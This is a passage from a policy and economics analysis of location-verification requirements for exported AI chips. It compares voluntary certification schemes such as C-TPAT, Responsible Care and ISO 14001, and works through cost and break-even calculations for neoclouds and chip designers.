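- **The industry acts as one company.** Nvidia's dominance makes this less unrealistic than in most industries. But other chip designers would also benefit if Nvidia's tracking prevented a law, without paying for it, and the neoclouds that have to run the software are not at the table.
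- **Both sides know the costs and the probability.** Industry and supporters disagreed about the cost, and the probability changed abruptly when news of Huang's affair broke.
- **The company keeps its promise.** A regulator can measure smoke from a chimney. It has more trouble confirming that an unaltered monitoring program is running on a server in Johor.

The events of late 2026 show how much the first assumption matters. The negotiated bill, with its tracking requirements, appeared eight days after Nvidia announced its own condition for foreign neoclouds. If Nvidia hoped to prevent the law, it acted too late or offered too little. It may still have influenced the bill's details, but there is no public evidence of a bargain.

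The threat of legislation was probably strong enough to make Nvidia act, as the model predicts, since the company made its optional tool compulsory only when the bill was on course to be added to the defence package.

### Early adopters before a deadline

Once a company believes the law will pass whatever it does, it only has to decide when to pay for compliance. Adopting early is then much cheaper than it looks, because the company would have to pay later anyway.

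Take a neocloud with 1,000 GPUs for which location checks would cost $500,000 to set up and $200,000 a year to run. These figures are only illustrations. If no law is in prospect, the first year costs $700,000. If the law will certainly apply in a year, the neocloud has to pay the $500,000 soon anyway. By starting now, it loses a year's interest on that sum, say 10%, and pays one extra year of running costs:

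$50,000 + $200,000 = $250,000.

If the neocloud puts the chance of the law at 80%, and would drop the checks after a year if the law failed, the expected extra cost is

80% × $250,000 + 20% × $700,000 = $340,000.

The law also limits what the neocloud can earn. Suppose that verified chips rent for 5 cents more per GPU-hour and each is in use for 6,000 hours a year, so that the premium brings in $300,000 a year. Without a law, the neocloud makes $100,000 a year after running costs and needs five years to recover its investment, if competitors do not copy it. If a law is certain, early adoption pays off within the first year but gains the neocloud only $50,000. After that, every competitor has the same checks and customers have no reason to pay extra.

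An expected mandate makes early adoption less risky but also less rewarding. A company may install cheap checks a year early, but it has little reason to develop an expensive feature if it would have to charge a premium for several years to recover the cost. The change from 180 days to one year doubles the time in which an early adopter can charge that premium, but also the time in which it pays running costs that its competitors avoid.

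A chip designer may gain more from the chance to shape the standard than from any premium. The June amendment would require techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, and it would make Commerce consult industry before setting the rules. A company with a working system on more than 100,000 GPUs can give officials evidence of feasibility that its competitors lack. If Commerce accepted reports from Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia could keep using the system it had already built, while another designer might have to develop an equivalent. A small neocloud has no comparable influence and would mostly gain experience.

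Shaping the standard can also backfire. A company that demonstrates a stronger check shows that it is feasible, and Commerce may then require it of everyone, even if that company wanted it to stay optional. This gives designers a reason to show that basic tracking works and to stay quiet about anything more demanding. Commerce could counteract this by rewarding the first company to offer a stronger check, for instance with faster licences for a fixed number of years. The June amendment would let Commerce develop such an incentive, but a designer would have to invest before knowing whether Commerce would do so.

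## Voluntary certification in other industries

Companies in older industries have also had to decide whether to pay for certification before knowing what it would earn them. Owners of green office buildings hoped for higher rents, much as a cloud provider might hope to charge more for verified computing. Importers who secured their supply chains hoped to get through customs faster, which is a form of preferential access. Chemical companies and factory owners mainly wanted a better reputation with the public and regulators. These schemes have run long enough to provide evidence on who joined, what they gained and whether their behavior improved.

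### Higher rents for green offices

Owners of American office buildings can voluntarily apply for the Energy Star label, which the government awards for energy efficiency, or a LEED rating, a private certificate that covers the building's wider environmental effects. Certified buildings may also be newer or on better streets, so higher rents alone would not show that the label adds value. Eichholtz, Kok and Quigley (2010) addressed this in *Doing Well by Doing Good?* by comparing certified buildings with otherwise similar ones nearby.

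In a working-paper version of their study, which covered about 10,000 certified and ordinary buildings, Eichholtz and colleagues estimated the premium for certification at roughly 3% on rents and 16% on sale prices. The sale premium is probably larger because the buyer of a whole building also gains from lower running costs and fewer empty floors. The rent premium is the more useful guide for a neocloud, which cannot expect much of a resale gain because its chips lose value quickly. On an H100 rented at $2.40 an hour, a 3% premium would be about 7 cents an hour. Google's surcharge for confidential computing is higher, at about 10%.

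Some of the rent premium reflects lower energy bills. The premiums varied with the buildings' energy-saving features, and more efficient buildings sold for more than the label alone would explain. The label also seems to have some value of its own, but only that part would apply to a location check, which doesn't make a chip faster or cheaper to run.

*The Economics of Green Building* (Eichholtz, Kok and Quigley, 2013) found that neither a large increase in the number of certified offices nor a property slump had affected the returns on them. Among certified buildings, rents and values fully reflected differences in energy efficiency. These findings are encouraging for early adopters, but most offices were still uncertified at the time. Tenants also save the same amount on electricity regardless of how many of their neighbours do. A location check offers the customer no such saving, so its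 premium would probably shrink faster as more suppliers adopted it, as happened when every large cloud company met the encryption standard.

### Faster customs clearance

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), which began in November 2001, when American officials feared terrorists might hide a weapon in a cargo shipment. A company that joins agrees to meet minimum security standards, such as screening its staff, controlling the seals on its containers and checking its business partners. In return, CBP, which inspects imports, treats the company's cargo as less risky.

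The U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) program has three tiers for importers. An importer reaches the first by submitting a description of its security and becoming certified. It moves to the second after CBP's specialists check that the measures exist, including at its suppliers. An importer that exceeds the standards can reach the third. With each tier, CBP's computer system can give the importer's shipments a lower risk score, which makes an inspection less likely. If CBP selects a member's shipment for inspection, it moves that shipment ahead of non-members' cargo where possible. Approved truck companies can use special lanes at the Canadian and Mexican borders.

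The programme grew from 8,166 members in 2010 to 11,490 in September 2016. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives almost 11,000 for August 2025, and reports that members brought in over 51% of American imports by value in the 2023 financial year.

How much faster members' goods move is less certain. CBP had advertised that third-tier members' shipments were nine times less likely than non-members' to undergo a security examination, and second-tier members' shipments about 3.5 times less likely. But when GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) examined CBP's records for 2011 to 2015, members did not consistently have fewer examinations or shorter waits. CBP's staff then found apparent errors in the records, so CBP could not show whether its advertised figures were right.

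In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Accountability and transparency features* (2024), the agency put importers' savings from fewer examinations at $46 million for the 2023 financial year. About 30% of members are importers, so the average saving was roughly

$46 million / 3,300 ≈ $14,000.

An importer with thousands of containers presumably saves far more than this, and a small one far less. The costs can easily be as large as the savings. FreightWaves' *Many companies claim C-TPAT security program generates ROI* describes an early University of Virginia survey in which half the importers reported spending money on teaching their suppliers about security, at an average of $10,900. This was only one of the costs listed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CTPAT members see benefits but seek improvements, study finds* reports that more than half the respondents to a later survey had at least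 moderate costs for things such as physical security and staff.

Members are still fairly satisfied. In a 2010 University of Virginia survey, 42.1% said the benefits outweighed the costs and 14.9% said the opposite. The rest thought the two were about equal or said it was too early to tell. *Balancing Supply Chain Security and Economic Efficiency* (2022) reports that the share who saw a net benefit was 30.2% among companies certified for less than a year and 47.7% among those certified for more than five. The benefits may take years to arrive, or disappointed companies may have left before the survey. *Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program* (Gina, Farrelly and colleagues, 2021) reports that, of 3,279 members surveyed, about half saw a net benefit and 83% had never considered leaving.

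Many importers contractually require their truck companies to belong to C-TPAT, so a truck company that dropped out could lose customers. FreightWaves found that carriers, customs brokers and manufacturers joined mainly to win or keep business, at a time when only importers received direct benefits from CBP. Similarly, if a large AI developer that rents from several neoclouds required location checks in its contracts, those neoclouds would have a reason to install them even if BIS offered nothing in return.

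Small importers were harder to attract. In FreightWaves' *Small firms fail to see benefits of joining C-TPAT*, a trade consultant blames CBP for failing to draw a "bright line" between members and non-members. The programme's success may have made this harder. Once members account for half of all imports by value, CBP cannot move them all to the front of the queue, and Gina and colleagues report that members complain about crowded fast lanes. Priority for scarce chips would also lose value if most buyers qualified for it.

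### Members who broke the rules

As early as 2005, GAO warned that C-TPAT gave importers reduced scrutiny "with limited assurance of improved security". GAO's 2026 review suggests that the problem persists. GAO counted about 215,000 security incidents, such as seizures of drugs and counterfeit goods, in American cargo between the 2020 and 2024 financial years. C-TPAT members were involved in about 2,200 of them, or 1%.

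That record proves little, although it looks excellent for companies that handle half of imports by value. CBP inspects members' cargo less often, so it has fewer chances to find problems. Its count of members' incidents also excludes those that field offices discovered or members reported themselves. Express parcel services, whose business differs from that of a typical importer, were involved in 81% of all incidents.

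CBP's guidance called for a full investigation whenever a member was involved in an incident, but its staff carried out only 35. They suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members involved, although the records contain duplicates and gaps. GAO describes an air carrier that stayed in the programme after a seizure of prescription medicine in September 2021. CBP suspended the carrier two years later, after another 37 incidents. The carrier had a further incident on the day CBP reinstated it in April 2024, and by the end of September it had had 76 incidents.

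CBP had 157 staff for C-TPAT and a budget of $40.5 million a year, or about $3,700 per member. BIS would get about ten more employees under the Chip Security Act. It would have far fewer companies to watch, and signed replies from chips could automate some of the work. But C-TPAT shows that even a much larger staff may not follow up every warning.

### Responsible Care, a scheme without sanctions

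CBP could expel members. The American chemical industry's trade association had a similar power on paper when it created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, but did not use it. Several accidents had badly damaged the industry's reputation, especially the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the failures of others.

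Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had six codes and more than 100 management practices. The codes required a programme to reduce waste, for example, but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent the results to the association. By the time of the main study, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short, and a board member described its approach as gentle persuasion without the threat of punishment.

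King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, tested whether the scheme reduced pollution. They could do so because American law requires factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme. The data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and calculated

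relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A positive result means that the facility was dirtier than similar facilities. This comparison matters because large companies were more likely to join, and their total emissions would have made members look bad even if their plants were cleaner.

Companies with high relative emissions were more likely to belong to the scheme. Membership gave them some protection from critics, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they had earned it. Well-known companies and those that depended heavily on chemicals also joined more often, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

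After joining Responsible Care, members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies. Some of King and Lenox's calculations showed members improving more slowly, but this result disappeared when they compared each company with its own record over time, so the evidence that the scheme made members worse is weak. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Companies outside the scheme reduced their pollution faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies that had not joined.

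The models explain little of the variation between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would make them look dirtier. Still, the data show no sign of the improvement the scheme promised.

The nuclear industry's scheme seems to have worked better. The sociologist Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, who faced less economic competition than chemical companies. It could also turn to the government regulator, and twice gave it an assessment of a plant. One of those plants was ordered to shut down. A location scheme for AI chips could work similarly if Nvidia or an independent auditor reported missing chips to BIS, which could then refuse licences.

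By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective schemes need both an impartial check on compliance and pressure from government or campaigners.

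### ISO 14001 and outside audits

ISO 14001, an environmental standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996, already included an impartial check. A factory that adopts it must review its effects on the environment, decide who is responsible for them and plan how to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard concerns management and does not limit pollution. A factory may declare its own compliance, but to get the more convincing certificate it must bring in an outside auditor, who returns every year.

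Certification initially costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site, and it takes staff time afterwards. The auditor may also uncover violations that interest the government. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined whether certified factories obeyed the law more often. The study covered 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution rules, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001, and counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when each was breaking those rules.

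Self-selection makes it difficult to tell whether certification works. A well-run factory might join because it already complies and expects to pass. The certificate would then look effective even if it changed nothing. A factory in trouble might also join to placate its inspectors, which would make the certificate look useless even if it helped.

Potoski and Prakash handled the problem in two steps. They first estimated each factory's probability of joining from its size, emissions, past violations and inspections, its neighbours' education, and its state's laws. They then estimated how certification affected later violations, controlling for past violations and correcting for unmeasured traits that might influence both joining and compliance. The correction is easier to estimate with a variable that affects whether a factory joins but does not otherwise affect its compliance. They chose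 emissions, because American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, so a factory can emit a lot without breaking them. This assumption is open to doubt, since a badly maintained plant might both pollute more and neglect its paperwork, but the results did not depend on it.

Certified factories spent an estimated 25 fewer days a year in violation than they would have without certification, or about 7% of the year. Without statistical adjustments, the difference was only about four days a year, with certified factories out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustments and is only as reliable as they are. The effect was somewhat smaller among factories with a perfect record, which had less room to improve.

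The pattern of joining also differed from Responsible Care's. Factories that were always in compliance and those that never were had about a 1% probability of joining, the lowest of any group, compared with 1.8% for those in violation about half the time. An annual audit may deter the worst offenders, for whom certification would be expensive and risky. Optional chip tracking deters smugglers for the same reason. A chip scheme that relied on members' own declarations would be more likely to attract companies with something to hide.

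Later work mostly supports the result. Prakash and Potoski report in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average, though the value of the standard's reputation varies between countries and policies. Lim calls the wider literature on voluntary programmes "not conclusive" but cites several studies in favour of ISO 14001.

### Reputation as a club

Potoski and Prakash explain voluntary certification schemes with the economic theory of clubs. A club provides a benefit that members can share without using it up and that outsiders cannot have. In a voluntary scheme, this benefit is mainly reputation. For example, a factory can advertise its ISO 14001 certificate without making certification less useful to other certified factories, while uncertified factories are excluded. To earn this reputation, companies do things that benefit the public and that they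 would not otherwise have done.

Potoski and Prakash interviewed nine environmental regulators for evidence of ISO 14001's reputation, and all nine saw the certificate as a sign of some commitment. Ford was also requiring its suppliers to obtain the certificate. The managers of three certified factories were less sure that ordinary consumers noticed it. A neocloud's customers are businesses with technical staff, so they could understand a location certificate more easily than a car buyer understands an environmental one, but they might not care about it.

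A shared reputation is also easy to exploit, because a company can join a voluntary program, skip the expensive work and still benefit from the good name that others have earned. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this free riding and the tendency of poor performers to join.

Cheating can destroy a club, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose customers would pay 10 cents more per GPU-hour to be certain that a provider's chips had never left the building. Proper checks cost an honest provider 6 cents, while a cheat spends 1 cent on paperwork. Customers cannot tell honest providers from cheats, so they pay for the certificate according to the share of members they believe are honest.

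| Honest members | Value of the certificate | Profit of an honest member | Profit of a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 cents | 4 cents | 9 cents |
| 90% | 9 cents | 3 cents | 8 cents |
| 60% | 6 cents | None | 5 cents |
| 50% | 5 cents | Loss of 1 cent | 4 cents |

Below 60%, honest members lose money and have a reason to leave. Each departure makes the certificate less valuable, so more honest members leave, until most of the club's members are companies it was supposed to exclude. Audits and expulsion prevent this by making it risky to cheat while the certificate is still valuable.

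Potoski and Prakash note that club membership no longer distinguishes anyone if everybody belongs. This is bad for the members but good for the public if they all comply. Universal membership in a club for location checks would be best for export enforcement, but the last owners to join would get almost no commercial reward.

### Why some schemes changed behaviour

The schemes differed in what members gained, who checked them and what happened to those who failed.

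| Scheme | Benefit to members | Who checks | Consequence of failure | Committed buyers | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green offices | Higher rents and sale prices | Independent rating bodies | No certificate | Tenants and investors | Rents about 3% higher |
| C-TPAT | Fewer inspections, faster lanes | CBP | Suspension or removal, applied unevenly | Importers that require it of truck companies | High membership; no reliable measure of better security |
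| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Protection for the industry's name | The members themselves | None in practice | None evident | Pollution fell no faster than elsewhere |
| ISO 14001 | Reputation with regulators and customers | Outside auditors, for certified sites | Risk of failing the annual audit | Companies such as Ford | About 25 fewer days a year in violation |

Outside auditing is the clearest difference between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care, and both regulators and managers told Potoski and Prakash that it discouraged shirking. The studies of the two programs are hard to compare, however, because one measured legal violations and the other measured pollution. A factory could avoid violations by keeping better records, without polluting less.

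The evidence on expulsion is weaker than the theory might suggest. ISO 14001 seems to have changed behaviour, although Potoski and Prakash found no obvious way for it to punish members who fell short. Perhaps the prospect of an annual audit was enough for factories whose violations came from neglect. It would not be enough for a member that gained a lot by cheating. The case of C-TPAT's air carrier shows that membership rules have little effect when the organiser does not enforce them.

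Committed buyers seem to do more to keep a scheme running than to make it effective. Truck companies stay in C-TPAT because their customers require membership, but those customers may not ask how good the security is. Responsible Care survived for a similar reason, since companies had to take part to belong to the trade association. High and stable membership is therefore poor evidence that a scheme does any good, and the same applies to the number of GPUs enrolled in Fleet Intelligence.

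Visible benefits help members decide whether to stay, but the benefits also need to depend on good behaviour. A tenant's electricity bill falls only if the building is efficient, so the owner cannot fake the benefit for long. By contrast, a C-TPAT member can continue to receive fewer inspections after its security has deteriorated, and having fewer inspections makes the deterioration harder to notice. The Validated End-User programme had the same weakness when it relied on a single review.

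### Where the comparison with AI chips is weak

Certification helps customers choose among many sellers whose quality they cannot judge. The ISO 14001 standard had tens of thousands of certified sites, whereas most advanced AI chips come from one company, Nvidia. A dominant seller can impose a check on all its customers without waiting for an industry to agree, and it can enforce membership more strongly than a trade association can, by refusing to sell chips. But Nvidia loses a sale whenever it expels a buyer, so it is not the disinterested auditor that King recommends. There are many more neoclouds than chip designers, so the older schemes are a better guide to how neoclouds would behave.

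Scarcity also affects which rewards make certification worthwhile. An office tenant can usually compare certified and uncertified buildings, but a company that urgently needs 10,000 GPUs may take whatever it can find. A provider that can rent out every chip therefore has little reason to buy a certificate to attract customers. But priority in a queue becomes more valuable as the queue gets longer, so C-TPAT is a more relevant example than green buildings while chips are scarce. If supply catches up with demand, green buildings may become the more relevant example.

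A certified office building can earn a premium for decades, but a neocloud has to replace its chips every few years. In the 2010 survey, fewer than half of C-TPAT members saw a net benefit even after five years, by which time a GPU may be close to obsolete. A certificate for the provider's records and staff would last longer than one for a particular chip. The checks would still have to change much faster than customs rules do. CBP first updated C-TPAT's security standards in 2020, almost two decades after the programme began, and a chip scheme updated that slowly would be testing for attacks on hardware no longer in use.

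The older schemes mostly dealt with negligence, cost-cutting and ordinary crime. Potoski and Prakash think that ISO 14001 worked partly because it helped managers discover rules they were unknowingly breaking. Someone who ships GPUs to Shenzhen through a front company already knows the rules. At the earlier estimate of almost $19,000 per chip, the smuggler could earn more from one shipment than a legitimate business would lose by forfeiting a 3% premium for years, and a shell company has no reputation to protect. C-TPAT is the closest comparison because it faces professional drug smugglers, but they do not usually have a government's laboratories to help them forge a container seal, while chip smugglers could get that kind of help from China's government.

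It would also be hard to tell whether a chip verification scheme worked. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care had failed to speed up improvement because every large factory, member or not, had to report its emissions to the government. Nobody publishes comparable figures for diverted chips. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a record of exported chips, which could fill part of this gap if Commerce chose to create it and let independent researchers use it.

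## A worked calculation for an early adopter

A neocloud considering location checks cannot look up how many customers it would gain or lose by adopting them, but it can estimate the costs and work out how large the gains would have to be to cover them. Published cost estimates range from under $1 million for several years to as much as $12.5 million every year.

### What location checks cost

Of the location methods that CSET assessed in September 2026, only inspectors' visits and timed replies met its standards. To compare their costs, Feldgoise and his co-authors simulated how many diverted chips each method would find in more than 10 million scenarios, he told Tavenner. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to guesses about how much smuggling there is, although all the scenarios share the same basic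 model. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial" and expects timed replies to scale better than visits as companies install more chips.

Avellar thinks better of mail-in checks than CSET does. An official would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to, for example, a US embassy. A smuggler whose chips were in Shenzhen would find that difficult, while an honest owner would lose little. In a fleet of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, engineers already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate a neocloud with 10,000 chips swaps 45 a year anyway. If officials asked for another 20, each of them away for five days, the lost rent at $2.40 an hour would be

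20 × 120 hours × $2.40 ≈ $5,800,

or eight times as much if the rest of each server had to stop too. CSET rejected mail-in checks on security grounds, and Avellar concedes that an owner could move a serial number from one chip to another.

A similar trick can fool inspectors during visits. Avellar cites a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. An inspector can catch this by making each chip sign a message, so visits, the oldest method, also work better with attestation.

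The published dollar figures for timed replies go back to IAPS. In its 2024 study, IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer later credited IAPS with a much higher estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. Avellar gives the resulting total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus under $1 million for firmware, and credits both figures to the 2024 study. But the calculation in that study, which IAPS calls "extremely tentative", assumes fewer and cheaper servers.

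| | IAPS, 2024 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | Several dozen at most | 100–500 |
| Yearly cost per server | $2,000–$6,500 | About $25,000 |
| Set-up | $1,500–$3,000 per server | Under $1 million for firmware |
| Total for three years | $300,000–$900,000 with 40 servers | $7.5 million–$37.5 million, plus firmware |

Part of the difference comes from what the landmark servers are for. IAPS's 2024 figure is for a system that only has to rule out China and other restricted countries. A few landmarks are enough for most of a continent that is far from those countries, and only places such as East Asia need one for each large city. Finding out roughly where a chip is takes many more. In a later plan for implementing the checks, IAPS cites two experiments that achieved an accuracy of about 100 km, one with 80 landmarks in Europe and the other with 450 in the United States.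 AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide.

Each server costs roughly 4 to 12 times as much in the later estimate as in the earlier one, and the number of servers does not explain the difference. The higher price may cover better security or staff, but neither Transformer nor Avellar breaks it down. Renting servers could reduce the cost. The demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud, according to Transformer.

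The higher figure, $12.5 million a year, is safer for planning, and it is still small if enough chips share the network. Spread over a million exported chips, it comes to $12.50 per chip, while a chip rented out for 80% of the year at $2.40 an hour earns about $16,800. If BIS ran the network, the bill would be less than 3% of the $450 million the administration requested for the agency for 2027. A neocloud with 10,000 chips that built the same network for itself would spend between $250 and $1,250 per chip each year, so early adoption is realistic only if a chip designer or someone else provides the servers.

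### Honest mistakes and missed chips

Neither estimate includes the neocloud's own work, which depends on how often the system wrongly flags a chip. In 2024, IAPS used real internet delays to test a rule based on the speed of light in a vacuum. It found that the rule would often fail to clear chips that were quite close to a landmark, perhaps in more than half of cases. Internet routes can be very indirect: a round trip from Seoul averaged 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and 349 milliseconds to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

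Under IAPS's later plan, the landmarks would time signals to one another over known distances to calibrate the conversion of delays into distances. Each landmark would typically contact the chip 20 times and keep the fastest reply. The system would flag a chip only if suspicious readings persisted over hours or days. Chips in the same building share much the same connection, so a poor route would probably affect the whole site. The provider could then fix the problem for all of them at once by paying for a better connection or asking for a nearer landmark.

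This more forgiving method is easier to cheat. A smuggler can lease a private optical fibre that is faster than the ordinary internet, which makes a chip look closer than it is. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. At the earlier estimate of almost $19,000 profit per smuggled chip, the profit from seven chips would cover a month at the highest price. But the trick doesn't work over long distances. A round trip between China and Kuala Lumpur would take about 20 milliseconds even on a perfectly straight fibre, and a chip in the city should respond faster than that. Extra landmarks are therefore most useful near the borders of restricted countries.

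Timed replies also provide no information until somebody installs the chip and connects it, as Avellar points out. Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, so the system would often show only that a chip had never come online, and only if somebody had a record that it should have. CSET would therefore make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. The extra trouble may deter smugglers, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know by how much.

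These limits affect the early adopter's income as well as the public benefit. If BIS doubts that a clean location record means much, it has less reason to offer faster licences or more chips in return.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that a cloud provider earns *R* a year in rent without verification. Whether verification pays depends on six other quantities:

- *o* is the share of output that the checks cost in lost speed.
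- *s* is the share of sales that earn a premium.
- *m* is the premium, as a share of the ordinary price.
- *A* is the yearly margin on business that the provider gets only because it is verified.
- *L* is the yearly margin on customers who leave because of the checks.
- *F* is every other yearly cost, such as staff and audits.

The provider has (1 − *o*) of its output left to sell. A share *s* of it sells for (1 + *m*) times the ordinary price and the rest for the ordinary price, so the average price rises by a factor of (1 + *sm*). Verification pays if

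*R* × [(1 − *o*)(1 + *sm*) − 1] + *A* − *L* − *F* > 0.

The formula assumes the provider could have sold the lost output. A provider that rents by the hour may not notice the loss at first, because a slower chip still earns its hourly rent. But its customers get less work done for their money, and those who don't care about verification will expect a discount about equal to the value of the lost output.

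Take a neocloud with 10,000 chips that it rents out 80% of the time at $2.40 an hour, the middle of the range that SemiAnalysis gave for an H100 in March 2026. Its revenue is

10,000 × 8,760 hours × 80% × $2.40 ≈ $168 million a year.

If verification slows every chip by 5%, the neocloud loses $8.4 million. At $2.00 an hour, the bottom of the range, revenue would be $140 million and the loss $7 million. With no other costs or gains, the premium it needs is the same at either price:

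*m* = *o* / [*s* × (1 − *o*)].

If verification slows the chips by 5% and every customer pays the premium, the neocloud breaks even at a premium of 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%. This is slightly above 5% because the neocloud earns the premium only on its remaining output. If all the chips run slower but only a fifth of customers pay the premium, those customers have to cover the whole loss, and the break-even premium rises to 26.3%. If the neocloud turns on verification only for the fifth of its chips that these customers rent, 5.3% is enough again.

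Nearly all the cost of location checks is in *F*, because signing replies barely slows a chip. For example, $1 million a year would pay for four staff at $200,000 each, a $125,000 share of the landmark network and $75,000 for audits. The table shows the premium the neocloud needs in each case.

| | 5% slowdown, no other costs | 5% slowdown and $1 million | No slowdown, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
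| Every customer pays | 5.3% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| A fifth pay, all chips verified | 26.3% | 29.4% | 3.0% |
| Only that fifth of chips verified | 5.3% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

In the last row, the $1 million is the same however many chips the neocloud verifies, so verifying a fifth of them no longer brings the premium all the way back to 5.3%.

The table helps explain why cloud companies sell confidential computing as an option. A 10% surcharge, about what Google charges, covers a 5% slowdown on the machines whose users want the protection, but it would be far too little if every machine slowed down and only a fifth of customers paid the surcharge.

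A neocloud cannot make location checks optional in the same way. If it tracks 2,000 chips and leaves 8,000 untracked, BIS learns little about whether it is smuggling, so it has to verify all 10,000, even if few customers care. Fortunately, this is the check that barely slows the chips. The neocloud would need to charge 1.4 cents more per chip-hour if every customer paid, or about 7 cents more if a fifth did. It could absorb 1.4 cents without telling its customers, but 7 cents is a real premium for something that, as far as anyone has shown, few of them want.

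### Additional chips and lost customers

Access to more chips can cover the cost even if customers pay no premium. Suppose that a fifth of the rent is profit after the neocloud has paid for the chip, the building, electricity and staff. Each additional chip then earns about $3,400 a year in profit, so 300 chips cover the $1 million. The 1,500 additional H100s allowed under the larger of Burga's two quotas would earn about $5 million a year, the same amount as a 3% premium on every sale.

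A dollar of lost sales reduces the neocloud's profit by more than a dollar of sales from additional chips raises it, because the neocloud has already paid for the chips that go idle. It saves only some electricity and a few other costs. If those savings are a tenth of the rent, each lost dollar of sales reduces profit by 90 cents, while each dollar earned on an additional chip adds 20 cents. The neocloud therefore needs $4.50 of new sales to make up for each dollar it loses.

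The next table applies this to location checks. The figures are in millions of dollars a year and are rounded.

| Situation | Premium | Access (*A*) | Lost customers (*L*) | Other costs (*F*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of customers pay 3% more | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| No premium, 1,500 more chips | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.0 | +4.0 |
| Premium and chips, but 5% of sales lost all year | 1.0 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 1.0 | −2.5 |
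| The same, but new customers arrive within a month | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | +4.4 |

With 1,500 additional chips and no premium, the neocloud comes out behind if it permanently loses more than about 2.7% of its sales. How quickly it can replace customers therefore matters as much as how many leave. While chips are scarce, other customers will soon rent the idle machines, so distrust costs the provider little. In a glut, the same departures could cancel both the gain from access and any likely premium. No one has yet documented a cancelled order, so a value of *L* near zero is a reasonable starting point for a neocloud whose customers are mostly American or European. One that rents largely to foreign governments should be more careful about assuming so low a value.

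If running the whole fleet in confidential mode slowed every chip by 5%, the gain in the second row would become a loss. The neocloud would lose $8.4 million on its existing chips, and the 1,500 new ones would earn $3.8 million instead of $5 million because they would run slower too. It would end up $5.6 million a year worse off, even though the same quota easily covers the cost of a location check.

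When a supplier makes the checks a condition of sale, as Nvidia has for neoclouds outside the United States, *A* becomes the business that a provider would lose by refusing. If the neocloud planned to add 3,000 chips a year, refusing would cost it about $10 million in yearly profit after one year of missed purchases and $20 million after two. No premium in the cloud market comes close to that, and even the 5% slowdown and the staff together would cost less, at $9.4 million.

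Banks might also charge lower interest on loans secured by chips whose location the borrower can prove, and insurers might charge less to cover them. The savings could be substantial, since 10,000 chips at $25,000 each are worth $250 million. But including a discount in the calculation would be wishful without a documented example.

### The same calculation for a designer and a customer

For a large chip designer, *F* is almost negligible. At the top of the later estimate, the firmware and the first year of the landmark network cost $13.5 million. With a gross margin of 70% on a $25,000 chip, the designer recovers this by selling about 770 additional chips. Cancelled orders for 770 chips would erase that gain. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the designer gains more sales in markets that verification opens than it loses to distrust. Burga is optimistic, arguing in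 Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that verification would let companies "ship more chips to countries that are maybe semi-trusted".

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says that Foster, who says Nvidia privately called tracking feasible, did not ask why the company wasn't already doing it voluntarily. Based on the arithmetic, the reason may be that in 2025 Nvidia saw that it might lose foreign customers, while nobody was offering it additional sales in return.

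The cost matters more for a smaller designer. If it exported 20,000 chips and paid for its own network of 500 servers, it would spend more than $600 per chip in the first year. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. If several designers could share those servers, this would also remove most of the small designer's disadvantage.

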